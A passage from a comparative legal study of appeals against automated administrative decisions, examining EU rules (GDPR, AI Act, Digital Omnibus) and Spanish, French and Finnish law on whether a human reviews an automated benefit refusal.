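The Act also misses much of what public authorities actually automate. Its definition of AI is not meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people, which is what the housing program does. The difference between the two regulations is easiest to see if the same benefit is refused in four different ways:

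| How the authority refuses the benefit | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Articles 14 and 86 |
|---|---|---|
| A program applies written rules and no official takes part | Applies, if the program evaluates personal aspects | Do not apply |
| A learned model decides and no official takes part | Applies | Apply, though the GDPR already provides the explanation |
| A learned model advises and an official really decides | Does not apply | Apply |
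| A program with written rules drafts and an official really decides | Does not apply | Do not apply |

In the last row the applicant has only her national appeal.

The AI Act classifies credit scoring as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so a bank customer flagged by such a system cannot use Article 86. The exemption belongs to the entry on credit scoring, so it does not appear to cover a welfare agency whose model decides whether to withdraw or reclaim benefits. It is less clear whether a model that only selects claimants for investigation is high-risk, because the agency could argue that the model measures suspicion and not eligibility. Tax assessments are not on the high-risk list.

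### The dates, and the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, stated that Articles 14 and 86 would apply from 2 August 2026. It gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply, unless they significantly changed the design before then.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. It was meant to cut compliance costs for business, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). The package would delay the AI Act's high-risk rules by up to sixteen months, according to CADE's *EU Council agrees position to simplify implementation of AI rules*. The rules would then apply to benefit systems from December 2027 at the latest. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that the member states' ambassadors confirmed a compromise on 13 May 2026, a week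 after talks between the EU institutions. The amendments then needed a vote in the European Parliament and approval by the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments.

If the Commission's proposed delay applies in full, an authority introducing a new benefits model in December 2026 has another year before it must comply with Article 14. Otherwise, the duty has applied since August 2026. Article 86 is outside the chapter the Commission wanted to postpone, but it depends on that chapter's classification of high-risk systems, so anyone who relies on Article 86 before that chapter applies is likely to face a dispute over whether the article is in effect yet.

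The GDPR amendments have moved more slowly. The Commission wanted Article 22 to begin with a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed, instead of a person's right. It also wanted to make clear that a company may automate a decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The member states' first draft compromise removed the restructuring, and the digital rights network EDRi welcomed the removal in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's April explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirmed that the compromise kept the prohibition and clarified only the exception for contracts.

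For public authorities, the omission matters more than either change. The Council of the EU's draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), renumbers the paragraphs but still names human intervention only for contract and consent. Adding point (b), which covers decisions authorised by law, would settle the dispute between the literal and broader readings. If the legislature adopts the old wording again, supporters of the literal reading can argue that it knew about SCHUFA and chose not to add human intervention to the article, while supporters of the broader reading can argue that it accepted the CJEU's interpretation.

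The Commission also proposed letting controllers refuse access requests that people abuse "for purposes other than the protection of their data", which could affect appeals more directly. An applicant who requests her file to win a housing appeal arguably has such a purpose. Turki (2026), in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, describes a similar concern about employees, since Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work. The May draft would instead require demonstrable abusive intent, such as a deliberate intention to burden public authorities. An ordinary appellant has no such intention, but an authority might be tempted to attribute it to a persistent one.

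The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that the member states agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October. Negotiations can begin only once Parliament has settled its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026). Members of Parliament have tabled more than a thousand amendments, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* published by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. Article 22 therefore still has its original wording as of December 2026.

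### The Charter and the Council of Europe's AI convention

Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, on good administration, gives people the right to be heard before an individual measure is taken against them, to see their file and to be given reasons. Its text binds only the EU's institutions and agencies, though the CJEU has applied similar general principles to national authorities when they carry out EU law. Article 47, which guarantees an effective remedy before an independent tribunal, also binds national authorities when they carry out EU law. Housing benefit is normally governed by national law, so the Charter would apply to a decision about it mainly through the GDPR.

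Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles a person to review by a judge, but not by an official. It does not prevent a country from requiring an administrative appeal first. In *Puškár* (2017), which concerned a Slovak tax authority's list of people suspected of acting as company front men, the CJEU accepted such a requirement provided that it does not cause substantial delay or excessive cost and that the time limit for suing is paused during the appeal.

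Article 14 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI systems. People must receive enough information to contest decisions that a system made or substantially informed, and must have an effective way to complain to the competent authorities. The article therefore covers assisted decisions, as Article 86 of the AI Act does. Article 15 adds procedural safeguards for people whose human rights a system significantly affects. The convention's explanatory report gives human review, before or after the decision, as an example of such a safeguard, but the articles do not require it. The convention binds only the states and organisations that ratify it.

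## Spain: Article 41 of Law 40/2015 and the ordinary appeals

Spain has a general rule on automated administrative decisions, Article 41 of Law 40/2015, but no special appeal against them. Someone who objects to an automated refusal uses the same appeals, under Law 39/2015 on administrative procedure, as someone who objects to an official's decision. Whether a human ever looks at the case depends on how the two laws apply together, and their drafters do not seem to have considered that question.

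### What Article 41 requires

The first of Article 41's two paragraphs defines an automated administrative action as any act or action that a public administration performs entirely by electronic means, within an administrative procedure, and without the direct involvement of a public employee (reproduced in Ministerio de Hacienda, 2021).

If an official checks the figures before the letter goes out, the action is not fully electronic and Article 41 does not apply. The article also does not cover a chatbot that answers questions about parking, because the chatbot is not part of a procedure. Only "direct" involvement by an official takes an action outside the article, so writing and maintaining the software does not count. An official who starts an overnight run of ten thousand decisions is probably not directly involved in any of them, though the text could be read differently.

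The definition covers both an automatic receipt for a document and a refusal of housing benefit. *Propuesta normativa sobre la actuación administrativa automatizada* (Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico, 2025) reports that authorities have mainly automated simple tasks of little legal weight, such as issuing receipts. But the law does not limit which powers they may automate or how autonomous the software may be, so an authority could use a machine-learning model under Article 41 as freely as a program that follows written rules. Huergo Lora reads the article as sufficient authorisation for automation, because it presupposes the practice and does not require a further statute for each use.

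The second paragraph requires the authority to name in advance the bodies that will define the system's specifications, program it, maintain it, supervise it and control its quality. The authority must also name a body to audit the system and its source code "where appropriate", which in practice lets the authority decide whether there will be an audit. In Spanish administrative law, a "body" is a unit with its own powers, such as a directorate-general, so naming one does not commit any particular person to review anything.

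Article 41 ends by requiring the authority to indicate the body to be considered "responsible for the purposes of challenge". Huergo Lora takes this to mean the body to which the decision is attributed, rather than the body that will hear the appeal. A restatement of the rule in the state gazette, the BOE (2023), fits that reading, since it refers to responsibility for challenges to the automated act. The law needs such a body because Spanish appeals go to the superior of the body that made the decision or, if it has no superior, back to the body itself. A program has no superior, so the decision has to be attributed to an office.

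Tax law is clearer, because Article 96 of the General Tax Law of 2003 requires the tax administration to identify both the bodies that program and supervise an automated system and the bodies that will decide appeals. The 2007 law that Article 41 is based on followed the tax model, but its drafters changed the wording about appeals. An applicant can therefore learn from the Article 41 information whose decision she is contesting, but not who will review it.

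She may not know that her refusal was automated because, as Huergo Lora points out, the rules do not require authorities to disclose this in the decision. Her best clue is the signature. An official who decides a case signs the decision electronically, whereas an automated decision carries the authority's electronic seal or a code for verifying the document online. Royal Decree 203/2021, which implements the law, also requires authorities to publish an up-to-date list of their automated actions and describe how each one works, but few people who have just lost their rent money will think to check it.

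### The list of appeals in Article 13

Article 13 of the same decree requires the head of the competent body to authorise the automation in a resolution and publish it on the authority's official website before the program is used. The resolution must state which appeals people can bring, where they must lodge them and by when. It must also establish suitable measures to protect people's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests.

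The phrase about suitable measures comes almost unchanged from Article 22 of the GDPR, which expects the law authorising the automated decision to set out those measures. The Spanish decree leaves them to the head of the agency. Huergo Lora thinks questions this important should not be left to a regulation.

He finds the reference to appeals interesting because it seems to imply that people should have some additional way to challenge a decision made by a computer. He adds that the GDPR appears to imply the same, but that such extra remedies have not become established in practice.

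The wording of Article 13 gives this reading little support. Article 88 of Law 39/2015 already requires every administrative decision, automated or not, to state the available appeals, the body that receives them and the deadline, without ruling out any other appeal the person thinks fit. Article 13 repeats that formula nearly word for word. Its drafters most likely copied the standard clause, in which case an agency that lists only the ordinary appeals complies with it. The "suitable measures" would be a better basis for something new. An agency could use them to promise that an official will decide every appeal against the program, but it could also choose some other measure.

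In any case, the second paragraph of Article 13 binds only the central State. Spain divides its administrative law into "basic" rules, which apply to every authority, and rules that apply only to the State's own administration. As Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico note, Article 41 is basic but the second paragraph of Article 13 is not. Regional governments and city councils run most housing assistance, so the woman refused housing benefit probably could not rely on that paragraph.

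Some regions and cities have their own rules. Cerrillo-i-Martínez (2026), in *Spain*, describes a Catalan decree that requires a published resolution before an automated action is used. The resolution must identify the body responsible if someone contests the action. Madrid's 2021 guidelines require that body to be a management body with competence in the subject. Barcelona's 2022 decree requires the city to decide in advance who specifies, maintains and checks the software. Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico find that the two cities' rules add practically nothing to Article 41, and neither passage they quote covers who decides an appeal.

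### Whether a program could decide the appeal

Neither Article 41 nor Article 13 requires a human to decide the appeal. Cerrillo-i-Martínez confirms that Spanish legislation does not yet require human intervention when authorities use AI. Article 41 even seems to allow an authority to automate the appeal, because it covers any act in an administrative procedure, and an appeal is itself such a procedure. An authority that names the responsible body could apparently use a second program to decide appeals against the first program's decisions.

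Article 41 plainly permits automated refusals, so the statute on public employees cannot rule out an automated appeal merely by reserving functions that involve the exercise of public powers to civil servants. The same reasoning would rule out the automated refusal.

A better argument is that Article 119 of Law 39/2015 requires the body hearing an appeal to decide every question the case raises, whether or not the appellant has mentioned it. A program that can only add up incomes cannot do this. But this requirement is a safeguard only if the software is primitive. An authority that used a current AI model could at least argue that it had complied with Article 119. It would then have to rely on national law against the GDPR, which requires the intervention to come from a person.

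For now, Spanish appellants depend on authorities continuing to give appeals to officials.

### The housing refusal under Law 39/2015

Suppose a regional government runs the benefit and has named its directorate-general for housing as the responsible body. The refusal reaches the applicant on 10 March. A directorate-general normally has a superior, the regional minister, so she must bring a hierarchical appeal (*recurso de alzada*) by 10 April. If she goes straight to court, the court will not hear her case. She can submit the appeal to the minister's department or to the directorate-general, which then has ten days to forward it with the file and its own report. An appeal with the wrong name is still accepted as long as her meaning is clear.

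The appeal must be based on a breach of law, which makes it narrower than the review of expediency that the Council of Europe's recommendations allow. This makes no difference to her, because the authority has no discretion over the benefit. But someone asking for leniency under a hardship clause would have to show that the refusal was unlawful, not just ungenerous.

The lease could cause more trouble, because under Article 118 the reviewer disregards documents that the appellant could have submitted at the hearing before the decision but did not. The authority must offer that hearing unless it relies only on facts and evidence that the applicant supplied, and this refusal relied on the population register. If the program skipped the hearing, the reviewer should accept the lease, and the applicant has a second ground of appeal. But if the program sent an automatic notice giving her ten days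 to reply, and she did not understand what was wrong, a strict reviewer could refuse to look at the one document that proves her case. A conscientious reviewer would probably still check where the son lives, since the duty to decide every question the case raises is a good reason to do so.

If an applicant who was refused a benefit wins her appeal, the reviewing body can recognise her right to it. The reviewing body cannot leave her worse off than before she appealed. She goes without the money until the appeal succeeds. An appeal does not normally suspend the decision, and suspending a refusal would not give her the benefit. People facing a demand for payment are better protected because they can ask for suspension, which takes effect automatically if the authority does not answer within a month. The administration also cannot enforce an ordinary administrative penalty while an ordinary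 administrative appeal is still available.

The minister's department has three months to decide and notify her. If she hears nothing, she may treat the silence as a refusal and go to court. The department must still answer, and a late answer can be in her favour. But she may have completed a compulsory appeal without anybody opening her file, which is the most serious weakness in the Spanish system for someone who wants a human to look at an automated decision.

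Spanish law has a remedy for authorities that never answer. If an authority ignores an application until its silence counts as a refusal, and then also ignores the hierarchical appeal, the second silence usually counts as granting the appeal. This remedy doesn't help an applicant refused by a computer program, because the program always answers the initial application. In this one respect, she is worse off than if the authority had never answered it.

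She has two months to sue after an express decision on the appeal. If the authority has not issued one, that deadline does not apply, as the Constitutional Court held in 2014.

The route changes if a city council runs the benefit and the responsible body is the mayor, who has no administrative superior. The applicant can then ask for reconsideration (*recurso de reposición*) within a month, or skip it and sue within two months. If she asks for reconsideration, she can't go to court until she gets an answer or a month passes without one. The choice of responsible body under Article 41 therefore affects her route of appeal, although other rules about which body may decide a matter limit an authority's freedom to pick the more convenient one.

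If she misses the deadline, she can try an extraordinary appeal based on a document that shows the decision was mistaken. This appeal is meant for exceptional cases, and an authority might well object that she had the lease all along. A new application would be safer, but it would normally pay her only for future months.

### Taxes, pensions and fines

Two of the areas where automation is most common have appeals of their own.

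| Route | Who decides | Compulsory before court? | Time to file | Silence counts as refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical appeal | The higher body | Yes | 1 month | 3 months |
| Reconsideration | The same body | No | 1 month | 1 month |
| Economic-administrative claim (State taxes) | A specialised tribunal inside the administration | Yes | 1 month | 1 year, or 6 months in the shorter procedure |
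| Prior claim (social security benefits) | The same body | Yes | 30 working days | 45 working days |

A taxpayer can ask for reconsideration before going to the economic-administrative tribunals but does not have to. These tribunals are part of the finance ministry and are not courts. In 2020 the CJEU held that the central one was not independent enough to count as a court under EU law. They specialise in tax and are separate from the office that issued the assessment, so their review is more independent than reconsideration. For local taxes, most municipalities require reconsideration before a court case.

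Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico explain that Article 130 of the General Social Security Law allows automated decisions on unemployment benefit and most other benefits, as well as on registration, contributions and debt collection. It excludes non-contributory pensions, which go to people who have not paid in enough to earn an ordinary one. If the Alfa Premium system miscalculates someone's retirement pension, they must complain to the agency that made the decision before suing in the labour courts. Unlike the housing applicant, they can still complain after the deadline, as long as the underlying right has not expired.

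In labour law, an objection to an automated notice can bring in a human. Since 2021 the labour inspectorate has been able to issue infringement notices automatically. Under Royal Decree 688/2021, if the employer's reply puts forward facts that are not in the notice, or objects that the notice does not describe the facts properly, the authority assigns the file to an inspector, who must report on the objections. This happens before the penalty, so it is not an appeal. It shows that Spanish rule-makers can require human involvement in an automated procedure, though a tenant refused help with rent does not get this protection.

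The traffic authority halves most fines if the driver pays within twenty days, but payment ends the administrative procedure. The driver gives up the right to object and can afterwards challenge the fine only in court, and few people will hire a lawyer to dispute a hundred euros. The discount is reasonable for drivers who know they were speeding, but someone whose number plate the camera misread must give it up to have an official look at the photograph. Given the volume of automated speeding reports, this is probably how most Spaniards encounter automated penalties.

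### Regional limits and the Charter of Digital Rights

Several regions restrict what their authorities may automate, as Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico describe. Catalonia's 2010 law allows automation only for acts that a program can adopt using objective criteria and parameters. Andalusia's 2019 decree encourages authorities to automate arithmetic, certificates and the mechanical checking of legal requirements, and forbids automating activities that involve value judgements.

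Aragon's 2021 law provides that an action does not count as automated if the decision requires subjective criteria. The legislature presumably meant to forbid automation in such cases. Read literally, however, the provision excludes the most worrying systems from the definition, and so from the region's own rules on automated action. An authority would gain little from the literal reading, because the national definition in Article 41 would still cover those systems.

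Galicia has encouraged automation since 2019 wherever a program can incorporate the criteria for a decision. In April 2025 it adopted Law 2/2025 on artificial intelligence. According to Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico, the bill allowed automation of bound powers and, exceptionally, of discretionary ones if the system's designers had already exercised all the discretion. For example, an authority with discretion over how to rank grant applicants might set the points for each criterion before the program starts. This partly answers the objection that automation fetters discretion, provided that the authority makes those choices openly and has the legal power to make them.

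None of these limits would have prevented the housing refusal, because household income is an objective criterion and comparing it with a threshold involves no value judgement. The applicant's problem arose in a decision that looked too simple for the regional rules to exclude from automation. A draft decree in Aragon, as it stood in early 2025, went much further. It would have excluded purely automated procedures whenever they led to a decision with legal effects for the person concerned, so an official would have been involved in every housing case.

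The Charter of Digital Rights, which the Spanish government approved in July 2021, comes closer to a human appeal, but it is not binding. Cerrillo-i-Martínez quotes its statement that discretionary decisions "are to be made only by people", unless the rules provide for automated ones with suitable guarantees. This resembles Ponce Solé's reserve of humanity, with a wide exception. The Charter's section on artificial intelligence also recognises a right to ask for human supervision and intervention and to challenge automated decisions that affect one's person or property. If Parliament enacted that provision, Spain would have a general right to human intervention. Even then, the housing applicant might not benefit, because the provision covers decisions by AI systems, and the program that refused her only applies rules that people wrote.

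### A collegiate body instead of the ordinary appeals

Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico have drafted a new Article 41 that would expressly cover both rule-based software and AI. Before using an automated system, an authority would have to give a reasoned assessment of how far to automate, what legal effects to expect and how the system might harm people's rights. It would then have to publish a description of the system and how it is supervised. The draft does not ban automating discretionary powers, which is perhaps surprising because the two scholars doubt that AI can interpret a legal rule well enough. They base that doubt on a 2015 article that advances in AI have long since made outdated.

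The draft's fourth paragraph would let each administration assign complaints against automated actions to a collegiate body (a panel with several members). The complaint would be optional, would replace the ordinary administrative appeals and would come before any court case. The draft relies on Article 112 of Law 39/2015, which already lets the legislature replace the ordinary appeals in particular fields with a procedure before a panel that takes no instructions from superiors.

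Spain has used this model for years in access to public information. If an authority refuses a request, the person who made it can complain to an independent transparency council or go directly to court. Velasco Rico is vice-president of the body that hears these complaints in Catalonia, so at least one of the drafters has first-hand experience of such a panel.

For the housing applicant, the panel would have clear advantages over the minister's department. It would be independent of the people who bought the program. After many complaints about the population register, it would also recognise the problem when it came up again, whereas ordinary appeals about different programs go to different departments. Because the complaint is optional, she could also go straight to court.

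But the draft does not guarantee her a human reviewer. An administration "could" create a panel, so one that did not want the expense could keep the current system. The draft does not require a member to examine the file personally or the panel to hear from the applicant, and it sets no deadline of its own. A small panel handling complaints about refusals from a whole region might decide most of them by silence, as a ministry can now. A guaranteed reviewing officer would be less independent than such a panel but would exist everywhere, and a law that created the right could specify the officer's duties.

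The draft also drops the sentence about the body responsible for the purposes of challenge, which seems to be a loss. In an administration without a panel, people would still use the ordinary appeals, and those work only if someone counts as the author of the decision. The sentence is badly worded, but a new Article 41 would need to keep it or, better, follow the tax law and name the body that decides the appeal.

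### BOSCO and access to the source code

An appellant might also want to see the program itself. The leading case concerns BOSCO, the program for the electricity discount. The foundation Civio asked for its source code in 2018. The transparency council ordered the ministry to release other technical documents but not the code, and two courts upheld the refusal to disclose it. On 11 September 2025, in judgment 1119/2025, the Supreme Court reversed them and recognised Civio's right to the code, rejecting the State's intellectual property and security arguments.

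The judgment does a lot for public scrutiny but is of limited help to an individual appellant. Civio won under the law on access to public information, which anyone can use and which is separate from any appeal. Its case took seven years, while the housing applicant has one month to appeal. Other authorities will probably release their code sooner now, but she would still have to file her appeal first and add any arguments based on the code later.

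She would also find nothing wrong in it, because the mistake is in the register. Huergo Lora, who judges a decision by whether it complies with the law, thinks people do not usually need the code to contest a bound decision. The BOSCO case partly supports his view, because Civio had identified the problem with low-income widows well before it won access to the code. But no single widow could have shown that the program rejected all of them. That required examining the system as a whole, which is much easier with the code.

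Huergo Lora accepts that the code matters when nobody can repeat the decision by hand. The Italian teachers' assignments were one example. Another is a lottery to choose the panel that will fill a public job. If a computer draws the names, a disappointed candidate cannot apply the rules again and see whether the same people come out. An expert would have to examine the program to check that every eligible person had the same chance. As an alternative, Huergo Lora mentions running the lottery thousands of times to see whether everyone is drawn about equally often. The day before the BOSCO judgment, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about access to the source code of such a lottery.

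Most appellants would benefit more from a reform of the administrative file. People involved in a procedure have a right to see their file, and the reviewing officer and later the judge work from it. But Article 70 of Law 39/2015 excludes auxiliary information, such as the contents of computer applications and databases. An authority could use this exclusion to hand over the application form and the refusal, with nothing about how the decision was made. Tahirí Moreno (2025), in *La actuación administrativa algorítmica*, proposes classifying algorithmic decisions as administrative acts that must form part of the file so that they can be reviewed. If the file then included the data the program used, the housing applicant would see her son's name in the extract from the population register and know which document to send, without needing an expert or the source code.

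## France and Finland: a human decision on appeal as a condition of automation

France and Finland generally guarantee that a human will decide an appeal against an automated decision, and both make this appeal a condition of automating the decision. A Spanish authority, by contrast, can automate a refusal without that guarantee. The appeal is a large part of how France and Finland provide the "suitable measures" that the GDPR requires when national law authorises automated decisions. The French rule covers far more kinds of decision than the Finnish one, and the two rules require different things of the human who decides the appeal.

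### France: an exception to an old ban

France banned fully automated administrative decisions in 1978, in its data protection law, *Informatique et Libertés*. The Défenseur des droits, the independent office that defends users of public services, reports in *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024) that a Senate committee feared computers would bring automatic judgement into matters that call for nuance. By 2018 the government thought the ban was out of date. Among its examples was income tax, where detailed rules fix the amount and an official adds little to the calculation.

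Parliament kept the ban as the general rule but added an exception for individual administrative decisions, now in Article 47 of the 1978 law. Some senators proposed a much narrower exception in an amendment reproduced in the Sénat's *Aperçu de l'amendement* (2022). It would have allowed automated decisions only where the program strictly applied the law to facts established in some other way. The amendment failed, so Article 47 does not limit automation to simple cases.

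A group of senators then challenged the law before France's constitutional court. They argued that an authority that decides by algorithm alone gives up its power to assess individual situations. In the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018), the court replied that the authority still makes that assessment, only through the algorithm, using rules and criteria it has set in advance. This is a thin answer to the objection that automation fetters discretion. The conditions the court went on to describe are more reassuring. An authority may rely on an algorithm alone only if:

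- the decision states that it is based on an algorithm, and the authority explains the main features of the algorithm's use to anyone affected who asks;
- the person can bring an administrative appeal, which the authority must decide "without being able to rely exclusively on the algorithm";
- the algorithm does not process sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin, religious belief or sexual orientation.

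Article 47 itself ends with a version of the second condition. No decision on an administrative appeal may rest solely on automated processing of personal data, even if the appeal succeeds.

In France, the person can usually choose between appealing to the body that made the decision and appealing to its superior. Tax cases have their own compulsory claim procedure. The reviewing officer may look at the program's result and agree with it, but she also needs another basis for her decision. In the housing case, the son's lease would give her one. If the applicant sends no documents and writes only that the refusal is unfair, the officer's duty is less clear. She could recalculate the household's income by hand, or telephone the applicant and ask who lives in the flat. Either would probably satisfy the rule, but only the call would reveal the mistake.

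The guarantee has the same gap as the Spanish appeals. If the authority does not answer within two months, French law generally treats the appeal as refused. Such a refusal does not rest solely on an algorithm, because it results from the authority's failure to answer. One could still argue that it is unlawful, since the Conseil constitutionnel wrote that the authority is required to decide.

### Secret algorithms and sensitive data

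French law lets authorities withhold information that would reveal certain secrets, for example about public security or the detection of offences. According to the Conseil constitutionnel, the first condition means that an authority that cannot explain how an algorithm works without revealing such a secret may not base a decision on that algorithm alone, so an official must take part.

This could matter for the risk scores that France's family benefit funds use to choose which claimants to check. The commission on access to administrative documents refused to release the model in use, because people who knew the variables and their weights could cheat more easily. The Défenseur des droits asks whether such a score might count as a decision after the CJEU's SCHUFA judgment. If it did, the funds could not rely on the score alone, because the model is secret. Fifteen organisations challenged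 the scoring before the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, in October 2024.

The ban on sensitive data is stricter than the GDPR's own rule, and it keeps officials involved in much of social policy because files about disability or illness contain health data. Its scope is uncertain. The CJEU tends to count data as sensitive even when they reveal sensitive information only indirectly. A household register that lists two spouses of the same sex, for example, reveals their sexual orientation. On a broad reading, even the housing program might therefore be unlawful in France. The Défenseur des droits wants European guidelines on what counts as sensitive data and a debate about whether the ban is a good idea.

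### What the applicant has to be told

The duty to mention the algorithm is older than the 2018 exception. It comes from a 2016 law and is now in Article L. 311-3-1 of the code on relations between the public and the administration. *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* (Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Senate added the duty to the government's bill, against the government's advice, because people can use a right to ask about an algorithm only if they know there was one. The duty applies to both assisted and automated decisions, and protects companies as well as individuals.

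The letter only has to say that the decision is based on an algorithm and that the recipient can ask for more information. If she asks, the authority must tell her, in intelligible form, how far and in what way the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it processed and where they came from, which parameters it applied to her situation and how it weighted them, and which operations it carried out. The rules on what it must tell her began with the Premier ministre's *Décret no 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017 relatif aux droits des personnes* (2017).

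The housing applicant needs only the data and their sources. But she has to ask for them, so she should file her appeal without waiting for a reply.

If a fully automated decision does not mention the algorithm, it is void. The senators' amendment would have applied this penalty to assisted decisions too, but Parliament limited it to fully automated ones. Voiding a decision over a missing sentence is severe, but perhaps less useful than it sounds, since the authority can issue the same refusal again with the sentence added. The Défenseur des droits points out that the code has no penalty for breaching the other transparency duties. One of these requires larger authorities to publish the rules of their main algorithms online, and most have not done so.

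Ducros and colleagues tested the rights to information on fourteen algorithms, from the one in a metro turnstile to one that estimates the risk of tax fraud. Six replies dealt with the substance, and five of those were refusals. The sixth came from Pôle emploi, the public employment agency, which sent the source code of a program that sorts jobseekers' emails by priority. The sample was small and deliberately varied, and included private organisations, so it does not show how often an ordinary benefit claimant would get an answer. Still, the researchers succeeded only once in fourteen attempts, even though they knew exactly which legal articles to cite.

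### Algorithms that change their own rules

The senators also objected to self-learning algorithms. They argued that if a system can revise the rules it applies, the authority no longer knows the basis for its decisions, and nobody can publish the rules in advance.

The Conseil constitutionnel largely agreed. Article 47 requires the authority to keep control of the algorithm and any changes to it, so that it can explain to the person, in detail and in a form she can understand, how it used the algorithm in her case. The court concluded that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

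The court's limit on algorithms that revise their own rules without validation excludes less than some legislators intended. The amendment in the Assemblée nationale that spelled out the duty to explain was meant to stop authorities from relying on algorithms they can no longer control or explain. It gave the example of deep learning, which trains networks with many layers of artificial neurons. But developers train and test most machine-learning models before use, then leave them unchanged until the next version. If the authority checks and approves each version, the court's limit does not exclude the model.

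The duty to explain is the bigger obstacle. The Défenseur des droits quotes the lawyer Winston Maxwell, who thinks the exact weighting of the parameters in a learned model will remain a mystery, although some methods can show it approximately. "Parameters" here means facts about the applicant, such as her son's wages. France's data protection authority uses the word for the numbers a model learns in training. The deciding authority can print out all of those numbers, but they would be useless to the applicant. It is hard to establish how much a particular fact about her contributed to the result, and an authority that can say only roughly how much would have trouble claiming that it had explained the decision in detail.

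The Défenseur des droits goes further and questions whether authorities can use learned models even for assisted decisions, because the duty to disclose parameters and weights covers those too. Such a strict reading of the decree would rule out a lot of software that officials find helpful, so a court might look for a more flexible one.

### How real the human involvement is

An authority that cannot meet the conditions of Article 47 can avoid them by having an official approve the program's result and calling the decision partly automated. The ban on using sensitive data then no longer applies, and neither does the duty to control and explain the algorithm in the form that Article 47 requires. Whether the decision is in fact only partly automated depends on whether the official really makes it, and the Défenseur des droits found good reasons to doubt that officials do.

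French universities admit students through Parcoursup, a national platform. Each university ranks its applicants, often with an algorithm, and a committee is supposed to assess their merits before the head of the institution decides. In 2018, the University of Paris I received 14,777 applications for its law degree alone. Committees have about a month, so this one would have had to review roughly 700 files every working day. A senator noted in 2019 that the algorithm's first ranking at another Paris university had excluded a large share of the candidates, so no human had considered them.

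The other case concerns Affelnet, which assigns pupils to upper secondary schools. In 2021, a girl with good marks was refused by every school she had applied to. Her parents asked for the data and found that the score for her marks was 0.000. The education authority corrected the mistake. It told the Défenseur des droits that a zero could mean an exemption or an absence, but it had not checked which applied, and it produced no evidence that the committee responsible had discussed her. The Défenseur des droits concluded that the decision had been fully automated, despite what the rules said. It received only one such complaint but suspects that the practice is widespread. The committee probably reviews few files, since it missed a zero for a pupil with good marks.

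Like the European guidelines on the GDPR, the Défenseur des droits does not count a token approval, such as pressing "validate" every time, as human involvement. Following Maxwell, its report adds that the official must know how the algorithm works and where it fails, and must consider whether each case is unusual. One way to ensure this is to have the official do the same task as the program and then resolve any difference between the results. The report recommends binding criteria for what counts as human intervention. If the government does not adopt any, the report suggests a test proposed by the legal scholar Liane Huttner, based on the algorithm's output instead of the official's behaviour. If the output is clear, precise and complete enough to serve as the decision, the rules for full automation would apply even if somebody signs it.

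All of this is about the first decision. The Défenseur des droits had no particular comments on appeals, reasoning that they do not involve mass processing and that the ordinary rules already protect the appellant. That is plausible for a housing office with twenty appeals, but much less so if a faulty program produces thousands within weeks. One of the pressures the report describes also applies to appeals. An official who departs from the algorithm's result may have to justify this to her superior, while one who follows it does not. The report therefore does not show whether the French appeal works well or badly.

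### Finland: cases that need no individual consideration

France relaxed an earlier ban, whereas Finnish authorities were automating decisions before they had a proper legal basis for doing so. Finland's deputy parliamentary ombudsman and Chancellor of Justice both supervise the legality of official action. A committee of the Eduskunta, Finland's parliament, noted that they had found no such basis at the tax administration or at Kela, the social insurance institution.

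Finland filled the gap with chapter 8 b of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 1 May 2023 (Suomen säädöskokoelma, *Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta*, 2023). The chapter covers decisions that conclude a matter without a natural person checking and approving them. Under section 53 e, a program may make such a decision if the matter contains nothing that requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered whatever does. The program must apply processing rules that people have drawn up in advance from the law, which in effect excludes machine-learned models. The senators who lost in France had wanted a similar restriction.

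This limit differs from the line between bound and discretionary powers, because a bound case may still require an official to weigh the facts. For example, if two separated parents each say that their child lives mainly with them, an official has to decide whom to believe, even if the benefit rules are rigid. The program can then calculate the amount and issue the decision.

Like the Spanish regional limits, this limit would probably not have prevented the housing applicant's refusal, because her case appeared to need no consideration. A rule written in advance can send a case to an official if the data look odd, for example if the adult son has an employer in a distant city, but not if wrong data look normal.

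The appeal therefore has to catch such cases, and Finnish law is unusually explicit about it. The last paragraph of section 53 e provides that "a request for administrative review or a comparable request cannot be decided automatically". Such a request is a form of reconsideration. Section 53 f then makes the review a condition of automation. A program may decide only if:

- the natural person to whom the decision is addressed can request a review of it;
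- the request can cover every part of the decision;
- the review is free of charge;
- the authority that made the decision, or another one belonging to the same data controller, handles the request.

If any of these is missing, the authority may not automate the decision. The last one matches the GDPR, which requires the human intervention to come from the controller.

The one exception is that the condition does not apply if the automated decision grants a party's claim and the claim does not concern another party. A building permit that harms a neighbour grants the owner's claim but also concerns the neighbour, so the authority may automate it only if a review is available. The condition also seems to apply to partial success, since someone who claims 400 euros a month and gets 300 has not had her claim granted. But a person who applies for "the benefit" without naming a figure may have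 trouble showing that a low award refused her anything.

The decision must state that it was automated and where to find the authority's published decision to introduce the system. Unlike other decisions, it does not have to name a person who can give further information. There may be no official who knows the case, but a refused applicant might still want someone to contact.

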